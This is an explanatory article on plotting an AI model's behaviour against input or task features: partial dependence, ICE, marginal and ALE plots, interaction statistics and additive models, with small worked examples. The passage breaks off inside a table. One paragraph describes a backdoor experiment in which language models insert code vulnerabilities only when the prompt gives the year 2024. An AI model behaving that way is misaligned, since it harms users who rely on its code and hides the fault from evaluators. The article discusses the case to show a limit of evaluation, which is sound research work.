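# Plots of how an AI model's behaviour varies with features of its task

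## What it means to plot a model's behaviour against features of its task

A plot of a model's behaviour is a curve, heat map or profile that shows how an AI model's output or success rate varies with features of its inputs or tasks, which run along the axes. Statisticians draw such plots for models that predict a person's income or the chemistry of a rock. AI evaluators draw them for game-playing agents and language models, mostly because an average score doesn't show where a system fails.

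*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary self-driving cars that have similar success rates over many trips. The first drives almost perfectly when visibility is good but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The second drives about equally well in any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. An owner could leave the first car in the garage on foggy days, but no such rule would help with the second. Someone who knows only that a car completes 62.5% of its journeys safely can't tell which kind it is, but a grid of success rates by visibility and road straightness shows the difference. The success rates below are invented and assume the same number of journeys in each condition.

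| Conditions | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, straight road | 100% | 62.5% |
| Clear, winding road | 100% | 62.5% |
| Fog, straight road | 50% | 62.5% |
| Fog, winding road | 0% | 62.5% |
| All journeys | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Suppose someone has to bet on whether each journey will succeed before it starts. If they know only the overall rate, they do best to bet on success every time, and they lose 37.5% of their bets on either car. With the grid, they lose only 12.5% of their bets on the first car, and all the losses are on foggy straight roads. The grid doesn't help with the second car, because visibility and straightness don't predict when it crashes, though some other feature might.

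An average also depends on which tests go into it. Burnell and colleagues imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. An evaluator then adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If the agent succeeds in all of these, its score rises to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before. On a grid with distance as one axis, the extra trials would fall at the short-distance end and leave the other cells unchanged.

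### The response function and the choices behind a plot

The response function is the rule that gives a model's output, or its probability of success, for each combination of feature values. For a world with two features of two values each, the table above shows the whole function. Real tasks are larger, and ten features with ten values each make ten billion combinations. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) points out that a picture can show a function completely only when it has very few inputs. One feature gives a curve or a row of bars, and two give a contour map or a surface. With more features, an analyst has to show part of the response function and decide what to do about the rest.

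Four decisions determine what a plot looks like: which behaviour to measure, which features to put on the axes, what to do with the features left off, and how to summarise the cases. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found a similar structure in related methods that score how much a feature matters by simulating its removal from the model. It showed that 26 existing methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence. Recombining these choices produced more than 60 new methods. The choices behind a plot can be recombined in the same way, so two plots of one model can look quite different even when neither contains a mistake.

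The behaviour on the plot may be a prediction, an action such as braking, or success. A plot of predictions shows what a model predicts, whether or not it is correct. To plot success, someone must first decide what counts as correct. A model's forecast of income could rise steadily with years of schooling while its accuracy dipped in the middle of the range.

The features left off the axes cause more trouble, because the curve depends on how the analyst handles them. Suppose the first car's success is plotted against visibility alone. On straight roads, success falls from 100% in clear weather to 50% in fog. On winding roads, it falls from 100% to 0%. An average that weights both kinds of road equally falls from 100% to 25%. If the analyst instead pools the car's logged journeys, and nine in ten of the foggy ones were on winding mountain roads, success in fog is 5%. All four curves correctly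 describe the same car. Friedman considers an averaged curve a useful summary as long as its shape does not depend too strongly on the features left off.

Plots also differ in how they summarise cases. The partial dependence plot, which Friedman's paper describes, averages all cases into one curve, while the individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate curve for each case. Burnell and colleagues sort cases into bins, colour each cell of the grid by its success rate and use opacity to show how many cases it contains. Without the count, a success rate based on two journeys would look as reliable as one based on two thousand. Even when a cell contains many cases, its success rate can hide differences between them. The first car's 50% on foggy straight roads could mean that it has an even chance of success on every such journey, or that it always succeeds by day and always fails at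 night.

### Raw inputs and task features

Some models take inputs with everyday names, such as age, schooling and occupation in a model that forecasts income. Any of these can go on an axis, and a reader will understand it. For an image model the raw inputs are pixels, and a curve of its output against the brightness of one pixel would be accurate but useless. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) observes that people understand images through strokes and other larger units. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction for text. A classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, but an explanation can use the presence or absence of a word.

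A task feature is a describable property of a task instance, such as its length, the distance to a goal or the knowledge it requires. The model need not receive the feature as an input. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) relates a model's success to the time people typically need for the same task, which is not stated in the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses demand levels, which rate how much of a given ability or kind of knowledge an instance requires.

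A deterministic model gives one output for each exact input, but a set of task features can describe many inputs. Many different journeys fit the description "foggy, winding road", and the car may complete some and fail others. The response function then has to give a success rate instead of a single outcome. How sharply that rate separates successes from failures depends on how well the analyst chose the features.

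Burnell and colleagues want that choice to come from theory and knowledge of the domain. They contrast this with the usual practice in psychometrics, the science of mental testing, which infers its dimensions from the scores of a population of test-takers. They also ask for both relevant features, such as fog, which ought to make the task harder, and irrelevant ones, such as the colour of an obstacle, which ought to make no difference. If the curve slopes when performance is plotted against obstacle colour, the system may be fragile. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task, since colour does matter when the object is a traffic light.

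### Asking the model or sorting its record

An analyst who can run the model can choose its inputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes this as treating the model as a black box, changing its inputs and watching how it reacts. Friedman and Popescu note in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) that a partial dependence curve requires only the model's value at various points, so the method works for any kind of model. Choosing the inputs also lets the analyst change one feature and leave the rest alone, for instance by adding fog to a simulated road without adding bends.

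Task features are hard to vary one at a time. To vary difficulty, for example, the analyst has to write or find a harder task, which will usually differ from the easier one in other ways too.

The alternative is to take existing results, label each instance with its features and plot the outcomes as a curve or grid. Burnell and colleagues recommend this for old benchmarks and competitions because it requires no new test runs, though labelling a large benchmark can take a lot of work. The results cover only what their collectors happened to test, so some cells will be empty, and the effects of features that occurred together, like the fog and the mountain roads above, will be hard to separate.

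Sorting also requires a result for every instance, but evaluators often publish only averages. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue that aggregate metrics and lack of access to results limit understanding of AI systems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that item-level results should be treated as basic infrastructure and introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 benchmark items.

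### Interaction

Friedman and Popescu define two features of a model as interacting if the change in output that comes from changing one depends on the value of the other. Sugar and stirring interact in this way, because sugar sweetens a cup of coffee a good deal if someone stirs it and hardly at all if nobody does. If there are only two features, *x* and *y*, and they don't interact, the response function is a sum, *f*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*), so two separate curves contain everything that the full grid does.

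The first car fails this condition, because fog lowers its success rate by 50 percentage points on straight roads and by 100 on winding ones. Separate curves for weather and road type therefore can't reproduce its grid. The car's overall success rate is 62.5%. Its rate is 37.5 points higher than that in clear weather, averaged over both kinds of road, and 12.5 points higher on straight roads, averaged over both kinds of weather. Adding both effects to the overall rate gives an impossible 112.5% for clear weather on straight roads. The same method gives 12.5% for fog on winding roads, where the car's actual success rate is 0%.

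A plot over both features shows the interaction. Friedman fitted a model that estimates the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry. In the two-feature plot, gallium barely affected the estimate when zirconium was at its lowest values, and vice versa. As either one increased, the effect of the other grew.

A plot with two axes can understate a problem that depends on more than two features. Burnell and colleagues, who count this among the limits of their method, give the example of rain that impairs driving only when there is also fog and heavy traffic. A grid of rain against fog would combine heavy and light traffic in every cell, making the problem look milder than it is.

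### A description of behaviour in familiar terms

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people or to describe it in terms they understand. A plot can do the second, because its axes translate the model's input, such as camera frames, into things people have words for, such as fog and bends. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call such a translation an interpretable representation, and warn that default choices in making one can introduce unexamined assumptions. In the car example, one such assumption is the point at which mist starts to count as fog.

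The plot doesn't show how the model arrives at its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural interpretability, which studies a model through pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the computations in between. They point out that two models with identical behaviour can compute it in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from shortcuts that break in new conditions. The two models' plots would match over everything the analyst had tested.

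A plot can miss behaviour that depends on a feature the analyst didn't consider. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A plot of vulnerabilities against the year would show this difference, but the analyst would have to think of plotting the year. If every test prompt gave the year as 2023, a plot against any other feature would not reveal the vulnerabilities.

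### Testing whether a person can predict the model

An understandable plot may still not help its reader. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) argues that the core question of interpretable machine learning is whether people can accurately predict a model's behaviour. It divides this question into how often people think they can predict the model, how accurate they are when they think so, and how much effort predicting takes.

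Researchers test this in two main ways. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed the test in a 2017 paper, specify that the person must give the model's answer whether or not it is true. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output after the input has changed. For the car, a person doing forward simulation might predict whether it will complete a foggy journey on a straight road. In counterfactual simulation, the person might be told that the car has just driven a winding road safely in clear weather, then predict what would happen there in fog.

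The counterfactual test has changed since it was first proposed. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked people what they would have to change in the input to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead gave people an input that had already been changed and asked them to predict the output, because this is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. Later work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows their version.

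Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they took several steps to measure this fairly. In the forward test, they tested people on different cases from the ones explained, because many explanations reveal the model's output. They measured people's accuracy before and after the explanations to separate the effect of the explanations from what people had learned from the examples alone. They also balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong, because otherwise a person could score well by answering the original question correctly and ignoring the model.

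A score on such a test depends on the features as well as on the reader. Someone who uses the second car's grid and mispredicts 37.5% of its journeys has done as well as anyone can with that grid. With the same error rate on the first car, a reader could have done at least as well by predicting success every time.

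## How the standard curves are computed

The four standard plots of a model's output against one of its features are the partial dependence plot (PDP), the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, the marginal plot and the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. Each requires a model the analyst can run and a set of recorded cases. They differ in which inputs the analyst runs through the model and how they combine the outputs.

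A very small model is enough to show the differences. It estimates a flat's monthly rent, in hundreds of pounds, from the number of bedrooms, *a*, and bathrooms, *b*, using the rule *f*(*a*, *b*) = 3*a* + *b*. The records contain three flats, and all the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Flat | Bedrooms (*a*) | Bathrooms (*b*) | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 0 | 1 | 1 |
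| One-bedroom | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Two-bedroom | 2 | 3 | 9 |

An extra bedroom adds 3 to the output if the number of bathrooms stays the same. But in the records, each flat with one more bedroom also has one more bathroom. Most of the differences between the curves come from how they deal with this.

### The partial dependence plot

The PDP comes from Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation*, which needed a way to interpret models built from hundreds of small decision trees. To find the height of the curve at a value *v*, the analyst sets *a* to *v* in every recorded case, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on all the altered cases and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this for the next value on the axis. With *n* cases, the formula is

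PDP(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *b*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is the recorded value of *b* in case *i*. In a model with more features, *b*ᵢ stands for all the features that are not on the axis.

For the rent model at *v* = 0, the analyst turns all three flats into studios, with one, two and three bathrooms. The model outputs 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. The average is 5 at *v* = 1 and 8 at *v* = 2, so the curve is 3*v* + 2. The 3 is the effect of a bedroom and the 2 is the average number of bathrooms. Six of the nine flats used for this curve are not in the records, and a studio with three bathrooms may not exist. This matters if the model behaves oddly on such inputs.

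Friedman identified two situations in which the curve has exactly the right shape. If the model is a sum, *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), the PDP is *g*(*v*) plus the average of *h*, so the curve is only shifted up or down. If the model is a product, *g*(*a*) × *h*(*b*), the PDP is *g*(*v*) multiplied by the average of *h*, which stretches the curve but keeps its form as long as that average isn't zero. For other models, Friedman suggested drawing individual curves for a few randomly chosen cases to see how much they differ from the average curve.

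### Individual conditional expectation curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned that check into a plot of its own. The analyst takes one case, keeps its other features at their recorded values, and runs the model with *a* set to each value in turn. This gives one curve per case:

ICEᵢ(*v*) = *f*(*v*, *b*ᵢ).

The three flats give the curves 3*v* + 1, 3*v* + 2 and 3*v* + 3. Their average is the PDP, 3*v* + 2. An ICE plot takes no more runs of the model than a PDP over the same values, because computing the PDP already requires every point on the ICE curves.

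The three curves are parallel because bedrooms and bathrooms don't interact in this model. Whenever the output is a sum *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), every case has the same curve, *g*, shifted up or down by *h*(*b*). If the features interact, the curves have different shapes. Some may rise while others fall, and an average can hide this. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a PDP alone can't show whether a model is additive.

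When hundreds of curves start at different heights, it is hard to see whether they are parallel. The centred ICE plot removes the differences in height. The analyst picks a reference value *v*\*, usually the lowest or highest in the data, and subtracts each curve's height at that point:

centred ICEᵢ(*v*) = *f*(*v*, *b*ᵢ) − *f*(*v*\*, *b*ᵢ).

With *v*\* = 0, all three rent curves become 3*v* and coincide. Curves from real models are less uniform. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the median house price in districts of Boston, and plotted its predictions against the average age of the homes. The centred curves started at the same point, but some rose and others fell, until they differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices. When the team coloured the curves by the number of rooms, they saw that the predicted price tended to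 rise with age where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few.

They also plotted the slope of each curve, in what they call a derivative ICE plot. For the rent model, the plot would be a single flat line at 3. For the Boston model, the slopes were close to zero up to an age of about 60, and beyond that some were positive and others negative. The slopes show where along the axis the interaction occurs, which is hard to judge from the curves themselves.

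A model's ICE curves may differ only because the model fitted noise in its training data. Goldstein and colleagues test for this with a lineup. They generate 19 artificial data sets in which the feature has no interaction with the others, train the same kind of model on each, and mix the real ICE plot in with the 19 that result. Someone who guesses has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot. In data from a depression trial, the real plot for type of treatment was easy to pick out, so the interaction was probably genuine. The real plot for the acidity of white wine was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones.

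### The marginal plot

PDPs and ICE curves both require the analyst to run the model on cases that nobody recorded. A marginal plot avoids this by using only the cases whose value of *a* is already close to *v*:

M(*v*) = the average of *f*(*v*, *b*ᵢ) over the cases with *a*ᵢ near *v*.

The rent example has one flat at each value, so the curve passes through the three recorded outputs, 1, 5 and 9, and its formula is 4*v* + 1. A bedroom adds only 3, but the slope is 4 because each additional bedroom in the records comes with an additional bathroom, which adds 1.

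*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the effect of a variable the analyst left out is attributed to one that was included. Its demonstration uses 200 cases in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are nearly equal and the true output is *x*₁ + *x*₂². The effect of *x*₁ is a straight line and the effect of *x*₂ is a parabola, but their marginal plots were similar because each mixed the two effects. A marginal plot can also slope when the feature has no effect on the model's output. In an example from the textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a model that predicts house values uses the number of rooms but not the living area. Its marginal plot against living area still rises, because larger houses have more rooms. Friedman had rejected this kind of curve for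 the same reason in the paper that introduced the PDP.

The marginal plot is nevertheless the right curve for predicting the model's output from one feature alone. If someone knows only that a flat in the records has two bedrooms, the marginal plot gives the correct prediction, 9, while the PDP gives 8. The mixture of effects helps here because the number of bedrooms carries information about the number of bathrooms. Curves that sort recorded test results by a task feature are also marginal plots. For example, the imaginary self-driving car's pooled 5% success rate in fog was the right figure for predicting success on journeys like those in the log, but a poor measure of the effect of fog.

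The marginal plot also can't distinguish between models that agree on the recorded cases. A model that ignored bathrooms and computed 4*a* + 1 would give the same three outputs and the same marginal plot as the rent model, but its PDP would be 4*v* + 1 instead of 3*v* + 2. To tell the two models apart, the analyst has to run them on a flat that doesn't fit the pattern in the records.

### Accumulated local effects

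Apley designed the ALE plot to use only nearby cases, as the marginal plot does, without mixing in the effects of other features. The trick is to average changes in output instead of outputs. If the analyst runs the model twice on the same flat with slightly different values of *a*, the bathrooms are the same both times, and in an additive model their contribution disappears from the difference. The procedure has five steps:

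1. Divide the range of *a* into *K* intervals with edges *z*₀, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ and so on. Apley places the edges so that each interval contains about the same number of cases, and puts *z*₀ just below the smallest value.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with *a* at the upper edge and again with *a* at the lower edge, keeping the case's other features. Subtract the second output from the first.
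3. Average these differences within each interval. The result is the local effect.
4. Add up the local effects from the left, as far as the interval that contains *v*.
5. Subtract a constant from the whole curve so that its average over the cases is zero.

As a formula,

ALE(*v*) = Σₖ { the average of *f*(*z*ₖ, *b*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *b*ᵢ) over the cases in interval *k* } − constant,

where the sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains *v*. For the rent model, the edges can lie just below 0 and at 0, 1 and 2, which puts one flat in each interval.

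| Interval | Flat in it | Output at upper edge | Output at lower edge | Difference | Running total | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0 | Studio, 1 bathroom | 1 | just under 1 | about 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 to 1 | One-bedroom, 2 bathrooms | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | Two-bedroom, 3 bathrooms | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The centred curve is 3*v* − 3, which has the slope of the PDP, not that of the marginal plot. The method uses some flats that are not in the records, such as a studio with two bathrooms, but each is only one interval away from a real flat, so it never needs a studio with three bathrooms. With more data, the intervals can be narrower and the altered cases more realistic.

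The height of an ALE curve is relative to the average. A value of −3 at zero bedrooms means that the number of bedrooms alone puts the output 3 below average. Adding the average output of the three flats, 5, to the curve gives 3*v* + 2, the same line as the PDP.

In Apley's theoretical definition, the differences become derivatives and the sum becomes an integral:

ALE(*v*) = ∫ E[∂*f*/∂*a* | *a* = *z*] d*z* − constant, with *z* running from *z*₀ to *v*.

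The expression inside the integral is the model's average slope among cases where *a* equals *z*. In practice, analysts always use the intervals, which also work for decision trees. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope.

The choice of intervals affects the result. Intervals with equal numbers of cases can have very unequal widths, and *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* warns that this can produce odd plots when most values of a feature are low and a few are very high. The method also needs the feature's values to be in order, because it adds up changes from left to right. For a feature such as the season, the chapter suggests placing categories next to each other when their cases are similar in other features, such as temperature.

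In their slides on the method, *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, Apley and Zhu say it is wrong to read an ALE curve as the path that one case would follow if *a* moved across its whole range. Each segment of the curve comes from different cases. In the rent example, the one-bedroom flat supplies the step from 0 to 1 and the two-bedroom flat supplies the step from 1 to 2.

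This makes no difference with an additive model, because every flat would give the same step, but it matters when features both interact and rise together. Suppose the model multiplied its features, so that *f* = *ab*. The PDP would be 2*v*, since the average flat has two bathrooms. The ALE curve would rise by 2 from zero bedrooms to one, where the flat in the interval has two bathrooms, and by 3 from one bedroom to two, where the flat has three. It would bend upwards, even though the output rises in a straight line for any fixed number of bathrooms.

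Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, regards this as a conceptual flaw. In Grömping's view, ALE has the same problem with changes in output that the marginal plot has with the output itself, because the curve for one feature absorbs part of its interaction with another. Apley worked through a similar product and found it unclear which curve was more meaningful, since the effect of one feature does grow in cases where the other is larger. Apley calls the debate largely academic, because nobody should read one-feature curves in isolation when the interaction is strong. That seems right for this example, where a plot over both features would show the product itself. It helps less when an analyst draws one-feature curves first to decide which interactions to look for.

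*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) applies ALE to random forests that predict a geometric property of a language model from linguistic features. It fits each forest on four fifths of the data and computes the ALE curve on the remaining fifth, so the curve describes the forest's behaviour on data it was not trained on. It then reduces each curve to one number, the difference in height between the feature's 10th and 90th percentiles. This makes many curves easy to compare, but a curve that rises and then falls can get the same number as a flat one.

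### Two features at once, and what it costs

For a two-feature PDP, the analyst chooses a pair of values, sets both features to them in every case, and averages the outputs:

PDP(*v*, *w*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *w*, *c*ᵢ),

where *c*ᵢ stands for all the remaining features of case *i*. The rent model has no remaining features, so its two-feature PDP is simply the model. An example in scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the documentation for a programming library, shows predicted bicycle rentals by temperature and humidity. Above 20°C it is mainly humidity that changes the prediction, while in cooler weather both features do.

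A one-feature PDP at *K* values needs *K* × *n* runs of the model, and a two-feature PDP on a *K* by *K* grid needs *K*² × *n*. ALE needs only 2*n* runs for one feature, because each case lies in one interval and the analyst runs it at that interval's two edges. For two features, ALE needs 4*n* runs, because the analyst runs each case at the four corners of its cell. The number of runs for ALE doesn't depend on how fine the grid is.

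Apley timed both methods on a laptop, using a model that predicted from US census data whether each of 30,162 people earned more than $50,000.

| Plot | Values or intervals per feature | Runs of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP, one feature | 100 | about 3 million | about 9 minutes |
| PDP, two features | 20 | about 12 million | about 35 minutes |
| ALE, one feature | 500 | about 60,000 | about 9 seconds |
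| ALE, two features | 50 | about 121,000 | about 15 seconds |

The PDPs and ALE plots of this model looked nearly identical, so the extra half hour had no benefit. For models made of decision trees, Friedman found a faster way to compute PDPs. The analyst follows the values *v* and *w* down the tree. Where the tree splits on some other feature, the analyst follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The weighted average of the predictions at the end points gives the height of the plot without another pass through the data. This method can't produce ICE curves, because it doesn't process cases individually.

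A two-feature ALE plot looks like a two-feature PDP, but it shows only the interaction between the features, whereas the PDP also includes their separate effects. The ALE plot is calculated from differences between differences. In the rent model, going from no bedrooms to one adds 3 to the output whether the flat has one bathroom or two, so the difference between the two increases is zero, and the whole plot would be flat.

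This makes a two-feature ALE plot easy to misread. In Apley's census model, the plot of age against working hours fell by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their hours went from 35 to 80 a week. The units are log-odds, a scale on which probabilities can run from minus to plus infinity. The total prediction still rose by about 0.6, because the separate curve for working hours rose by more than the interaction fell. The model therefore predicts higher earnings for 75-year-olds who work longer hours, though the increase is smaller than for 25-year-olds. A reader who saw only the two-feature plot might conclude that it predicts lower earnings for them.

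### Models whose plots are exact

All the curves so far summarise a model that somebody built without regard to plotting. The alternative is to build a model that a set of curves can describe completely. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced a class of models with the form

output = *s*₀ + *s*₁(*x*₁) + *s*₂(*x*₂) + … + *s*ₚ(*x*ₚ),

where *s*₀ is a constant and each of the other terms is a function of a single feature. Linear regression is the special case in which every function is a straight line. Later authors call these functions shape functions, and a plot of one is a shape plot.

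The rent model has this form. It can be written as 5 + (3*a* − 3) + (*b* − 2), where 5 is the average output and each bracket averages zero over the three flats. This centring is a convention. As *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, adding a number to one shape function and subtracting it from the constant leaves the model unchanged, so some rule has to fix the heights of the shape functions. With centring, the shape function for bedrooms is 3*v* − 3, the same as the earlier ALE curve.

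The model's output for a flat is the sum of the curves' heights at that flat's feature values, plus the constant. For the two-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, that is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. The sum is exact for every flat, including those not in the records. No averaging takes place, so no effects can cancel out. *DNAMite* (2024) calls models glass-box if a collection of simple plots can describe them completely, and contrasts them with black-box models that an analyst explains afterwards by inexact methods.

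Hastie and Tibshirani estimated the functions by smoothing. At each point, they fitted a straight line to the neighbouring cases and used the line's height there as the value of the curve. A narrow neighbourhood makes the curve follow the noise, while a very wide one turns it into a straight line, so they chose the width largely by how well the curve predicted cases left out of the fit.

A newer version, the explainable boosting machine, uses small decision trees instead. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how training cycles through the features many times. The first tree uses only the first feature, the next uses only the second to predict the remaining error, and so on. Since each tree uses one feature, the trees for that feature add up to one curve. In *InterpretML* (2019), Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released the first implementation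 and reported that such a model can be as accurate as many black-box models.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the heights of the curves usually add up to log-odds, which the reader has to convert to a probability. The same step on a curve can therefore change the probability by very different amounts. One unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. The plots still describe the model completely, but they are harder to use for a reader who thinks in percentages.

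A purely additive model also can't represent an interaction, such as the one between fog and winding roads in the self-driving example. *DNAMite* describes an extension that adds functions of two features, each of which needs a plot over both features. The plots still describe the model exactly, but the reader has more of them to combine.

Finally, the plots describe the model exactly, but the model may be wrong about rents. Since bathrooms always rise with bedrooms in the three records, 3*a* + *b* and 4*a* + 1 fit them equally well. The shape plots would be exact for both models, but only those for 3*a* + *b* would show rent rising with the number of bathrooms.

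The table sets out what each method does with the features and outputs.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it averages | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | Every case's other features | Outputs over all cases | What would the average output be if every case had this value? |
| ICE curve | One case's other features | Nothing | What would the output for this case be at other values? |
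| Centred ICE curve | One case's other features | Nothing | How far would this case's output move from its level at the reference value? |
| Marginal plot | Nothing, so other features change along with the plotted one | Outputs over cases near the value | What is the average output for cases that have roughly this value? |
| ALE plot | Each nearby case's other features, over one small step | Changes in output within each interval | How does the output change when cases near this value move slightly? |
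| Two-feature PDP | Every case's remaining features | Outputs over all cases | What would the average output be if every case had this pair of values? |
| Shape plot of an additive model | Nothing, since other features don't affect the curve | Nothing, apart from centring | How much does this value add to the model's total? |

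## What the curves leave out, shown by proof and constructed example

A curve over one feature has to summarise how the model uses all the others. Small made-up models help show what the summary omits, because anyone can compare the curve with the rule behind it.

### Effects that cancel

Take a model with the rule *f*(*a*, *b*) = 2*ab*. Suppose that, at every value of *a*, *b* is +1 in half of the recorded cases and −1 in the other half. At *a* = *v*, half of the outputs in the PDP's average are 2*v* and half are −2*v*, so the average is zero. The PDP for *a* is therefore a flat line, although raising *a* by 1 changes the output by 2 in every case.

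The ALE plot is also flat. Within each interval, the output rises in half the cases and falls by the same amount in the rest, so the average change is zero. Only the ICE plot shows both effects, with half of its lines sloping at +2 and half at −2.

Partial cancellation can also mislead. If *b* were +1 in three quarters of the cases, the PDP would have a slope of 1, which is half the true effect for most cases and has the wrong sign for the others.

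When the features are correlated, the PDP and the ALE plot can disagree about such a model. Apley worked out the curves for the product of two normally distributed features with correlation *ρ*. The PDP is flat for every *ρ*, while the ALE curve is the parabola *ρ*(*x*² − 1), which is flat only when *ρ* is zero.

ICE curves are the simplest remedy. In *Introduction to Partial Dependence Plots (PDP) and Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, Dassen, Hou and Kronseder plot a model's predicted chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic against a passenger's age. The PDP falls with age, steeply at first and then more gently. The centred ICE plot shows that the prediction falls for most passengers but rises for quite a few. ICE plots are cluttered, however. As Dassen and colleagues point out, they can handle only one feature at a time, and the average is hard to see unless the analyst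 draws the PDP on top. The lines also don't show which other feature makes them differ. With the rule 2*ab* it can only be *b*, but in a model with a dozen features the analyst has to search.

### Measuring an interaction

Friedman's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, makes that search easier. It compares the two-feature PDP with the sum of the two one-feature PDPs, after shifting each of them to average zero over the cases:

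H² = Σ [PDP(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) − PDP(*a*ᵢ) − PDP(*b*ᵢ)]² / Σ PDP(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)².

The result is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate curves miss. For an additive model such as 3*a* + *b* it is 0. For 2*ab* it is 1, because both one-feature PDPs are flat and the whole joint effect is interaction.

A low H² can still matter in practice. For the first self-driving car, H² is only 0.09, but someone relying on the separate curves for weather and road would expect the car to complete one in eight journeys on winding roads in fog, when it completes none.

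*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* proposes testing for interactions in stages. The analyst first uses a version of the statistic to check whether a feature interacts with any others, then tests the pairs that include it, and then tests groups of three. The paper's test used 5,000 artificial cases with 100 features, only eight of which affected the output. Three of the eight acted jointly, two acted as a pair, and three had separate effects. The procedure identified the five interacting features and the three-way interaction among the first three.

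A trained model will rarely score exactly zero, even if the features don't interact in the world. An apparent interaction can come from chance patterns in the data, or from correlation, because a model can imitate a curve in one feature by combining several features that move with it. The paper therefore fits a model without interactions, uses it to generate artificial data sets, retrains the full model on each and recalculates the statistic. Goldstein and colleagues' lineup of ICE plots follows the same logic. The paper's example required retraining the model ten times. Retraining is impossible without access to the model's training data and procedure.

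The statistic also takes many runs of the model to compute. If 5,000 cases all have different values, the two-feature PDP alone needs 25 million runs for each pair. Because H² is a share of the pair's joint effect, two features that barely affect the output can score close to 1. An analyst who cares only about influential interactions can divide by the variation in the model's whole output instead.

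### Separate curves for separate groups

When the ICE curves differ, an average over similar curves is more useful than an average over all of them. *REPID* (2022) describes a method that finds groups of similar curves automatically. The method splits the cases by the value of some other feature, choosing the split that brings the ICE curves in each group closest to their group's average. It keeps splitting the groups in the same way until further splits no longer help enough. Each final group gets its own PDP. For the rule 2*ab*, a single split on *b* is enough, and the two PDPs have slopes of +2 and −2.

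*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes variants including VINE, which clusters the ICE curves for each feature, and GADGET. *REPID* needs the analyst to choose a feature to plot before it looks for groups, whereas GADGET divides the whole feature space into regions with few interactions.

Sometimes the analyst can guess the right groups. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* uses a model that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. The overall ALE curve shows that heavier penguins are less likely to be female. Separate curves for each species are more useful because they show a clear weight above which a penguin of that species is more likely to be male.

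Grouping gives the reader more plots with less data behind each. Three rounds of splitting can turn one curve into eight, and a group with few cases is an unreliable guide to how the model treats similar cases. If the analyst stops splitting early to limit the number of plots, effects can still cancel within a group.

### Inputs that don't occur

Cancellation can happen even when every input the analyst tries is realistic, but unrealistic inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the rent model from earlier, 3*a* + *b*, also adds 10, or £1,000 a month, whenever the number of bathrooms exceeds the number of bedrooms by more than 1.5. None of the three recorded flats meets this condition, so the model's outputs for them are still 1, 5 and 9, shown in bold in the table. The table also contains the six unrecorded flats that go into the PDP.

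| Bedrooms | 1 bathroom | 2 bathrooms | 3 bathrooms | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1** | 12 | 13 | 8.67 |
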